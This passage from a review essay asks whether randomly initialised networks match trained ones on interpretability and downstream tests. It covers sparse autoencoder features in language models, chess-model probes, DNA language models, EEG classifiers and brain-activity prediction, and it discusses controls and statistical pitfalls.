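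Reconstruction measures didn't separate the models well either. On most of them, the random models scored closer to the trained model than to the noise control. One common check replaces a layer's vectors with their reconstructions and measures how much worse the language model's predictions become. This check is meaningless for a random model, which predicts badly with or without the replacement.

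### One token or many

The features differed between the trained and untrained models. In the step-0 version of Pythia-6.9B, one feature at layer 12 was active on the token "trainers", whether the passage was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. In the fully randomised model, a feature at layer 20 was active on "Stark" in the names of a Mississippi town, a lighting company and a comic-book hero. The trained model also had single-token features, such as one for "Security" at layer 0, but it had a feature at layer 8 that was active on both "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

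Heap et al. measured this difference with entropy, calculated from the share of a feature's total activation that falls on each token in the passages that activate it most strongly. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but it was generally lower in the random models and did not rise in this way, because their features stayed tied to one or a few tokens.

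High entropy alone doesn't show learning, since the noise control had it throughout. Its features were spread over many tokens because they had no consistent relation to any of them. Plotting each feature's entropy against its description score is more informative. In random models, features that were active on more tokens generally had worse descriptions. The trained model, however, had some features that were active on many tokens and still matched their descriptions. These features are hard to detect in an average score because many others respond to a single word.

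This is a rough measure of abstractness because it counts different forms of a word as different tokens. A feature that activates on every spelling of one word would look more abstract than it is.

### Where the sparse structure could come from

Heap and colleagues consider two explanations for the good scores on random models. The first is that the input already has sparse structure and random layers preserve it. Suppose that an input vector is x = Dz + ε, where z lists the strengths of many features, most of them near zero, the columns of D are the features' directions and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

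Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

The strengths are the same and only the directions and noise have changed, so an autoencoder can look for the same features in the new vectors. This explanation suits text because each position holds one token from a large vocabulary.

Real networks also have nonlinear steps, so Heap et al. projected three sparse features into two dimensions and passed the points through a random two-layer network. When plotted, the input points formed arms along the features' directions. The arms remained in the output, with fewer points between them, which suggests that a random network may sharpen sparse structure as well as preserve it.

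The second explanation is that random networks create such structure. To test it, the researchers generated data in 256 dimensions from 512 known features, with five active on average. With a suitable sparsity penalty, an autoencoder recovered the features' directions almost perfectly. They then passed these data and, separately, Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation through a random two-layer network. Since the output has no known features to recover, they measured how sparse the autoencoder's activations could be for a given share of explained variance. Before the network, the structured data allowed much sparser activations than the noise. Afterwards, the difference was small, which suggests that a random network can make even noise look sparse.

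A repeat of the test used GloVe, a set of pre-trained word vectors, and only one random seed. The gap between the word vectors and matched noise was smaller from the start, and both became sparser after passing through a random network.

Heap et al. leave open which explanation matters more. The noise control favours the first explanation, at least for the descriptions. Structure that a network creates from fresh noise has no fixed relation to words, so no description of the text could predict it. Structure created by the network might still help explain why autoencoders reconstruct random models' vectors well. But the control is not a direct test, because its layers were trained.

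### Tests with answers fixed in advance

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a one-layer transformer. According to Heap et al., description scores in that study separated trained from random models, which agrees with the larger gap Heap et al. found in small models.

Board games allow a stricter test because the correct features are known. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studies eight-layer transformers trained to predict moves in chess or Othello. The models receive only lists of moves, not board positions. For chess, the paper defines 768 properties such as "there is a white knight on f3", one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares.

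The first measure, coverage, is the F1 score of the single feature that best predicts each property, averaged over all properties. The second, board reconstruction, uses 1,000 games to select features that predict a property with at least 95% precision. It then uses those features to rebuild the boards of 1,000 other games and scores the result with F1. In chess, autoencoders on the trained model reached a coverage of 0.48 and a board reconstruction of 0.85, compared with 0.11 and 0.01 on a random model.

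Features can get part of their board reconstruction score without following the game, because many pieces stay where they started. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that features from layer 1 of the chess model scored 0.52 when those pieces were counted, although probes find little information about the board in that layer.

Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because a rare word is both sparse and meaningful, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be sparse. The tests also differ. Any pattern that someone can describe, even a single token, can get a good description score, while Karvonen and colleagues required particular properties that usually depend on many earlier moves.

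*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, helps to separate these explanations because it compares both kinds of test on language. The paper trained autoencoders with about 16,000 features on layer 10 of Pythia-1B and of its step-0 checkpoint. Description scores, measured by detection instead of fuzzing, were only slightly higher for the trained model. The trained model did much better on tests with fixed labels, such as predicting a person's profession or a news article's topic from a few features. The choice of test therefore matters even when the data are ordinary text.

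In another *SAEBench* test, a classifier first learns professions from biased examples, such as only male professors and female nurses. The researchers then remove the features most associated with gender and measure how much the classifier improves on balanced examples. The trained model also scored clearly higher on this test. The random model scored higher on a third test, which removes the features for one class and checks whether the classifier for that class gets worse while the others don't. The researchers warn against reading much into this result, because the score measures changes from each model's own starting accuracy. Probes on the models' full vectors, without an autoencoder, were 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one.

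Two further measures distinguish trained from untrained models without using labels. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), co-written by three of Heap's co-authors, measures how the features entering a part of the network affect those leaving it. The Jacobian is the table of these effects, and it is sparse if each outgoing feature depends on only a few incoming ones. It was always substantially sparser in trained networks than in random ones. This measure describes the network's computation, whereas a description score depends only on where each feature is active.

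Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tested whether an autoencoder finds the same features when it starts from different random weights. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and treated two features as the same if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In trained GPT-2, about 52% of features were stable, returning in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, returning in at most 5%. In a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply and unstable features predominated, although the feature descriptions could still score highly.

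An unstable feature isn't necessarily an artefact. These autoencoders had 16,384 features for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so different runs on a random model may have learned features for different tokens. In trained GPT-2, Gerasimov et al. found that the unstable features from different runs occupied much the same subspace, but each run divided it differently. Judging by their descriptions, these features also resembled the single-token features of random models. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

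### Reading single dimensions

*The Signs Were Always There*, from June 2026, looks for readable features without training an autoencoder. It presents each token to the model on its own and records whether each entry of the resulting vector is positive or negative. For a concept such as animals, let p be the share of its example tokens with a positive entry in some dimension, and q the share among the rest of the vocabulary. The dimension's score is

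(1 + |p − q|) / 2,

and the concept's score is that of its best dimension. The paper counts a concept as readable if this reaches 0.75.

The three trained models clearly beat their random copies on this score. None of the 175 concepts was readable in the random copies of Qwen and Gemma, and 11 were readable in the random copy of Mistral. A search without predefined concepts, starting from 200 tokens in each random model, found only one group across all three. It contained "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding", which share no obvious meaning.

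The random scores are even weaker than they look, because chance is well above 0.5 when the score comes from the best of several thousand dimensions. With 50 example tokens, p varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.07, and the score by half as much. The largest of 2,560 such deviations, one for each dimension in Qwen, is typically about 3.7 standard deviations, which gives a score of

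0.5 + 3.7 × 0.035 ≈ 0.63.

In the paper's tests with random sets of tokens on the trained models, the upper end of chance was between 0.63 and 0.65. The random copies of Qwen (0.61) and Gemma (0.60) score below this range, and only the random copy of Mistral (0.68) scores above it.

This result is compatible with those on sparse autoencoders, although the paper presents them as a contrast. Heap and colleagues' random models mostly gave features for individual tokens, whereas this test requires many tokens with related meanings to agree, which random token vectors would not be expected to do. The test also examines one dimension at a time, so it would miss any structure in other directions.

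### Random autoencoders

The studies described so far trained autoencoders on random language models to test whether pre-training was needed to produce the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead applied partly random autoencoders to trained language models, to test whether an autoencoder has to learn its features to score well. If a fully trained autoencoder fails to beat this control, pre-training may still have taught the language model a great deal, since even random directions can pick up structure in a trained model's vectors.

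They used three versions. The first fixes the decoder at random values, which also fixes every feature's direction, but lets the encoder learn when each feature is active. The second fixes the encoder's weights instead. In the third, the "soft-frozen" decoder can learn, but each feature's direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The table gives results for one autoencoder design on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three runs.

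| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Probing scores are accuracies, with chance at 0.5. The editing test copies feature values from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then give Japan as the country Paris is in, but still give French as the language spoken there. Description scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

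Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the random baselines match fully trained autoencoders is too strong. None of the three baselines matches the trained autoencoder on every test, and the one that comes closest changes from test to test. In 30 comparisons across models, layers and designs, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better every time on explained variance, 21 times on probing and 20 times on editing. The editing test could hardly have shown a difference on layer 19 of Gemma, where every version scored between 0.49 and 0.52. The gaps on probing and descriptions are small, though, and a method that had found a model's true features should presumably beat the random baselines by more.

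Each feature in the soft-frozen decoder can also still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Raising the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity from 0.6 to about 0.31. With the higher limit, explained variance fell to 0.691, but probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681. These results are better evidence than those at 0.8 that the two tests depend little on learned directions.

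The researchers also tested fully trained autoencoders on artificial data. They built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs explained 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while another design, BatchTopK, recovered only three of the 3,200 yet still explained about 67% of the variance. An autoencoder can thus reconstruct vectors fairly well from mostly wrong features, which helps explain why reconstruction is a weak test of whether features are real, whichever part of the system is random.

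## Untrained models that match trained ones on DNA, EEG and brain data

On text, trained models usually beat copies of themselves with random weights once the test is strict enough, but results on biological data are less consistent. On some DNA tasks, pre-trained models do no better than their untrained copies, and on one set of EEG recordings a pre-trained network did clearly worse. Untrained language models can also predict, to some extent, how people's brains respond to a sentence.

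### Fine-tuning on DNA

Genomic language models read DNA as a sequence of the bases A, C, G and T, and learn to predict hidden or upcoming parts of it. In 2024 Vishniakov and colleagues compared seven of these models with randomly initialised copies on 52 tasks. In a paper first called *Genomic Foundationless Models*, they concluded that random models can match or surpass pre-trained ones, whether fine-tuned or frozen. *Improving Genomic Models via Task-Specific Self-Pretraining* (2025) gives two examples from their results, predicting enhancers (stretches of DNA that boost a gene's activity) and predicting histone marks (chemical tags on the proteins that DNA wraps around).

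A later version of the paper, *Tokenization to Transfer*, makes milder claims. It calls the random models "surprisingly strong baselines" and reports modest gains from pre-training, which depend on how a model divides DNA into tokens. Models that read one base at a time often match or beat larger pre-trained models that read longer pieces. Models with learned tokens of varying length seem to benefit from pre-training.

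Karpinsky, Mozziconacci and Delcey (2026), in *DNA Language Models*, found the same pattern. They fine-tuned three networks on 28 labelled datasets, starting from either pre-trained or random weights. DNABERT-2 is a transformer with variable-length tokens, while ConvNova and U-Net are convolutional networks that read single bases. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), multiplied by 100, for two of the networks. On this scale, perfect predictions score 100 and guessing scores about zero.

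| Task (number of datasets) | DNABERT-2, random start | DNABERT-2, pre-trained | ConvNova, random start | ConvNova, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where regulatory proteins bind, human (5) | 32.9 | 70.1 | 47.2 | 44.4 |
| Where regulatory proteins bind, mouse (5) | 50.2 | 68.4 | 66.3 | 67.7 |
| Promoters, where genes are switched on (6) | 54.3 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 74.3 |
| Splice sites, where cells cut RNA (1) | 55.5 | 85.0 | 86.4 | 84.6 |
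| Histone and related marks (10) | 42.3 | 56.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Variants of the COVID-19 virus (1) | 67.9 | 71.0 | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| All datasets (28) | 46.0 | 66.9 | 61.3 | 61.1 |

Pre-training raised DNABERT-2's average by 21 points, but it did not raise ConvNova's and hardly changed U-Net's (57.5 from random weights, 57.8 with pre-training). Without pre-training, ConvNova comes within 6 points of the pre-trained DNABERT-2, so testing only DNABERT-2 would overstate how much these tasks depend on pre-training. Nearly three quarters of the gap between the two models comes from the five datasets on human binding sites.

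DNABERT-2's tokens may contribute as much as its transformer to its poor results from random weights. When Karpinsky and colleagues gave ConvNova variable-length tokens too, its average fell to 49.7 even with pre-training. If "TATAA" and "TATAAA" are separate tokens, they start with unrelated random vectors, whereas a network that reads single bases receives two inputs that are already similar.

The convolutional networks also score about the same on average with and without pre-training, but their scores on individual datasets can differ widely. On one mouse dataset, U-Net scored 57.1 with pre-training and 38.0 without, while on one human dataset ConvNova scored 27.3 with and 40.7 without. The paper gives a single score for each case, so these differences could be real effects that cancel out in the average, or variation between training runs. Repeating the training with several seeds per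 dataset would show which explanation is right.

### Frozen DNA embeddings

As with the protein models, scores after fine-tuning don't show how much the frozen embeddings already contained. According to *Understanding Transfer Learning of RNA Foundation Models on Downstream Tasks*, pre-training on RNA helps mainly by giving fine-tuning a good starting point, and the frozen embeddings are not useful for every task.

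In *C3P*, Dufault, Xu and Moses (2026) tested frozen embeddings without training on any labels. For each bacterial gene, they found the other gene whose promoter had the closest embedding, and checked whether the two genes belong to the same groups of jointly regulated genes. Across 25 datasets from 17 species, existing DNA language models did not consistently beat randomly initialised versions of themselves. With the seven-billion-parameter Evo 2, the nearest neighbour had exactly the same group memberships 6.6% of the time.

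Training can help on this task. Dufault and colleagues' own network, C3P, reached 23.6% with 100 million parameters and consistently beat its random version. It learns to match each promoter to the protein that its gene produces, using embeddings from a frozen protein model, rather than to fill in missing DNA. Genes with similar functions often switch on together, so this brings related promoters closer together. The protein embeddings alone reached 12.5%, so C3P did more than reproduce them. However, C3P differs from the DNA language models in architecture, training data and objective, and the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

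The problem may be the pre-training objective. Regulatory DNA changes quickly in evolution even where its function stays the same, so much of what a model must predict during pre-training has little to do with function. *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) also argues that unseen DNA tokens are too hard to predict from their surroundings for a model to learn much about how tokens relate. Pre-training on measurements of what DNA does, such as gene expression, can work better. *Pretraining improves prediction of genomic datasets across species* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher accuracy on other tissues and species after pre-training on such data from humans.

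The choice of pre-training DNA also seems to matter. *GENEB* (2026) ranks frozen models on the 13 tasks where they differ most. Models pre-trained on many species or on eukaryotic genes took 32 of the 39 top-three places, and models pre-trained only on human DNA took one.

Another test compares frozen embeddings with counts of short DNA pieces. There are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible six-base pieces, or 6-mers, and their frequencies describe a sequence's composition without a neural network. In *What DNA Foundation Models Learn Beyond Sequence Composition*, Civale, Bagdanov and Magi (2026) trained the same type of classifier on these frequencies and on the embeddings of five pre-trained models, using 57 datasets. The 6-mer classifier beat the one trained on embeddings from Evo 2 (in a one-billion-parameter version) on 52 datasets, DNABERT-2 on 44, HyenaDNA on 40, Caduceus on 26 and NTv3 on 13.

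A model's embeddings could perform worse than 6-mer frequencies and still contain information that the frequencies lack, so Civale and colleagues also combined each model's embeddings with the 6-mer frequencies. Adding NTv3's embeddings raised the average MCC by 0.072 (on a scale up to 1) and improved results on 46 of the 57 datasets. Adding Caduceus's raised the average by 0.022. Each of the other three models lowered it, by as much as 0.075 for Evo 2. In principle, extra information shouldn't lower the score, but the classifier considers a random subset of features at each step, so adding hundreds of unhelpful ones may make it less likely to consider useful 6-mers.

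They then rearranged each sequence while keeping every 6-mer count the same. Even with retrained probes, MCC fell by 0.079 for NTv3, 0.030 for HyenaDNA and 0.013 for DNABERT-2. HyenaDNA's embeddings therefore carry information about sequence order that matters for the tasks, yet they added nothing to the 6-mers on average. Sensitivity to order isn't evidence of learning, since layers with random weights can also carry information about position. Running an untrained NTv3 through both tests would show how much of NTv3's advantage came from pre-training.

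Frozen embeddings do best on tasks that simple features can largely solve. In *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (2026), probes on four frozen DNA models reached 95% to 100% of the fine-tuned score on promoters, but did worse on splice sites. Promoters often differ from other DNA in overall composition, while a splice site depends on a few bases at exact positions, and averaging over the sequence tends to obscure that detail.

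### A win, a tie and a reversal on EEG

Zare's study of clinical EEG mostly tests REVE, a transformer pre-trained on more than 60,000 hours of recordings, but also tests BIOT, a much smaller one. Both models stayed frozen while a probe learned to predict a diagnosis or a seizure from their embeddings. The table gives ROC-AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5. The handcrafted features are standard summaries of the signal, such as the strength of each brain rhythm.

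| Task | Network | Pre-trained | Random weights | Random seeds | Best handcrafted features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or not (CHB-MIT, 23 patients) | REVE | 0.793 | 0.691 | 3 | 0.739 |
| Normal, mildly impaired or dementia (CAUEEG, 1,187 recordings) | REVE | 0.570 | 0.667 | 3 | 0.736 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia (59 people) | REVE | 0.767 | 0.574 | 3 | 0.671 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia (59 people) | BIOT | 0.687 | 0.633 | 1 | 0.671 |
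| Alzheimer's or healthy (65 people) | BIOT | 0.836 | 0.835 | 1 | 0.835 |

Pre-training helped REVE on CHB-MIT, a set of recordings from children with epilepsy. The three copies with random weights scored between 0.687 and 0.696, about 0.10 below the pre-trained model. Their scores vary too little for an unlucky draw of weights to explain that gap. The untrained copies still did far better than a random projection of the raw signal, which scored 0.505, so REVE's architecture evidently makes seizures easier to detect even without training.

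Zare reports no significance test for the difference between pre-trained and random REVE on CHB-MIT because the scores are not independent. Each of the 23 patients serves once as the test case while the probe trains on the other 22, so any two training sets share 21 patients. Three random seeds give 69 scores for the random networks, but these come from the same 23 patients, so a test that treated them as separate observations would overstate the evidence. The comparison between REVE and the best handcrafted features does have a confidence interval, computed by resampling patients. REVE led by 5.4 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 11.2. Pre-training clearly improved REVE, but the interval includes zero, so it may not have made REVE better than older methods.

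On CAUEEG, a collection from a Korean hospital, pre-trained REVE scored 9 to 10 points lower than its randomly initialised copy in all three runs. The scale of the input may explain this, rather than pre-training having removed information about dementia. Zare rescaled every CHB-MIT window to a standard deviation of 1 but left the CAUEEG signals unscaled, in volts. EEG voltages are usually tens of microvolts, so typical values would have been around 0.00001. A trained network has learned fixed offsets that suit its usual inputs, and these could swamp such small values. New networks often start with offsets of zero, so their normalisation layers can magnify the signal. Running both versions on rescaled recordings would test this explanation.

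Overlap between patients in the training and test data could also have helped the random copy. The CAUEEG data have no patient identifiers, so recordings of one person can appear in both sets, and a network can then score higher by preserving patterns specific to that person. On 172 test recordings without known overlap, REVE scored 0.565 and handcrafted features scored 0.717. The random copy would also need to be tested on recordings without known overlap.

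BIOT's tie on Alzheimer's disease is easier to interpret, because the probe averaged only 0.503 with shuffled diagnoses. Its score of 0.836 on the true diagnoses therefore reflects a real difference between patients and healthy people. Random weights and handcrafted features score nearly the same, which suggests the difference is something simple, such as the strength of certain rhythms. The interval for the benefit of pre-training runs from −4.6 to 6.0 points, so pre-training could still help or hurt moderately.

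REVE's biggest lead, 19 points on telling Alzheimer's from frontotemporal dementia, should also be treated with caution. When Zare averaged each person's embeddings and trained the probe on the averages, the probe scored 0.670, which was not significantly better than with shuffled diagnoses (p = 0.099).

### Predicting brain activity

To compare a language model with the brain, researchers record people's brain activity as they read or listen, run the same text through the model, and fit a regression that predicts the recordings from the model's embeddings. The brain score is usually the correlation between predicted and measured activity for text not used to fit the regression. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that untrained language models score well above chance. This may be because the architecture itself captures something about how people process language, as Badr AlKhamissi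 and colleagues argue in *Brain-like language processing via a shallow untrained multihead attention network*.

The match between untrained models and brain data is real but can be very small. In *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, random embeddings gave an average correlation of 0.019 with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and 0.018 with MEG, which tracks magnetic fields (both p < 10⁻¹⁶). A correlation of 0.019 corresponds to 0.019² ≈ 0.04% of the variance, although the average includes noisy measurements and parts of the brain that have little to do with language. In the same paper, across 32 architectures at 100 points in training, brain scores correlated with the ability to predict words at 0.57 for functional MRI and 0.77 for MEG.

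Much of what untrained models do predict seems to come from repeated words. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) compared untrained transformers with an untrained LSTM and an untrained GloVe, which is a fixed random vector for each word. GloVe and the LSTM fit the brain data best. If a word such as "the" always has the same vector, a regression can memorise the brain's usual response to it, much as probes memorised word endings. An untrained transformer changes the vector according to context, which makes this harder.

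This counts against the architectural interpretation but doesn't rule it out. A lookup table can't combine words, so it should do worse than a transformer if combining them is what matters. But a random transformer could add useful information about context while losing more by blurring the identity of words. Fitting one regression to word identity alone, and another to word identity plus the transformer's embeddings, would separate the two effects.

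The way researchers divide the data can also inflate brain scores. In many experiments, people read passages of several sentences, and the recordings contain slow changes unrelated to the text, such as changes in alertness. Sentences from one passage share these changes. If researchers assign sentences to the training and test sets at random, a model can predict part of the signal by giving sentences from the same passage similar embeddings. Suppose 4% of the variance in a recording is constant within each passage and differs between passages. A feature that only identifies the passage could then reach a correlation of √0.04 = 0.2. If researchers keep each passage entirely in one set, the same feature has no predictive value.

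Feghhi and colleagues demonstrate the problem in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024) with a control that contains only a smoothed code for each item's position in its passage or block, and no language. They urge researchers to stop using shuffled splits, and suspect that these splits led earlier comparisons between models to wrong conclusions. Untrained models can benefit from shuffled splits too, because sentences on the same topic share words and so get similar random embeddings. Feghhi and colleagues also attribute much of the untrained models' success to sentence length and position in the passage. Random weights preserve length well, as the protein maps showed, so a model can pass it on without resembling the brain.

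*Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* reports that training raised brain scores in the same brain regions regardless of architecture. In *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024) found that models predict brain responses even after a developmentally realistic amount of training, comparable to a child's experience. This weakens one reason for crediting the architecture for brain scores, which is that people learn language from far less text than large models do.

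It is less clear what training adds. *Neural Language Models* reports that a model's skill at predicting words is a poor guide to its brain score, which seems to contradict the high correlations in *Brains and algorithms partially converge*. Those correlations were calculated across a set of networks that included many barely trained ones, so they may mostly reflect the difference between little training and a lot. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, found that the representations within a model that best predict future words are worse at predicting brain activity than its other representations. They conclude that trained models predict brain activity well because they capture many different features of language, not because the brain shares their objective.

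The simple explanation of the untrained scores is more convincing on present evidence. To support the architectural explanation, an untrained transformer would have to improve predictions for entirely new passages when the regression already includes word identity, sentence length and position. The improvement should also disappear when researchers remove only attention.

### Interpreting a tie

When a trained and an untrained model get the same score, different explanations call for different follow-up tests.

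| Explanation | Further test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple features of the input are enough | Use those features alone, and then examples balanced so that they don't help | The features match both models, and both models fall to chance on balanced examples |
| The score is at its ceiling or floor | Use harder examples, fewer labels or a model that is known to do better | The two models separate, or the better model pulls ahead of both |
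| Fine-tuning taught both models the same thing | Reduce the number of labelled examples | The pre-trained model loses less |
| Pre-training taught nothing relevant | Pre-train the same architecture on other data or with another objective | The new version beats the random one |
| The architecture provides the structure | Compare several random architectures with simple features | Some random architectures beat both the others and the simple features |

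Matching scores are particularly easy to misread when both are low. *Inflammation-linked aging signals in frozen single-cell foundation models* uses probes to predict which of four age groups a blood cell's donor belongs to. For the network scGPT, balanced accuracy was 0.276 with pre-trained weights and 0.278 with random ones, where chance is 0.25. The paper attributes scGPT's signal to its input and architecture, but both scores are so close to chance that there is hardly any signal to explain. On the same cells, another network, Geneformer, scored 0.344 with pre-training and 0.236 without, so the data do contain information about age that the probes could not easily read from scGPT's layer.

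In another, more informative test of scGPT, *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* fine-tuned the model to predict how altering a gene changes the activity of others, with ten training runs per dataset. Average scores from pre-trained and random starting weights differed by only 0.004 (p = 0.89). Simple methods did better than either, so a limit on what anyone could predict doesn't explain the tie. Pre-training had not given scGPT a useful start, at least with that much labelled data. Repeating the comparison with a tenth of the labels would show whether fine-tuning had made up for the lack of pre-training.
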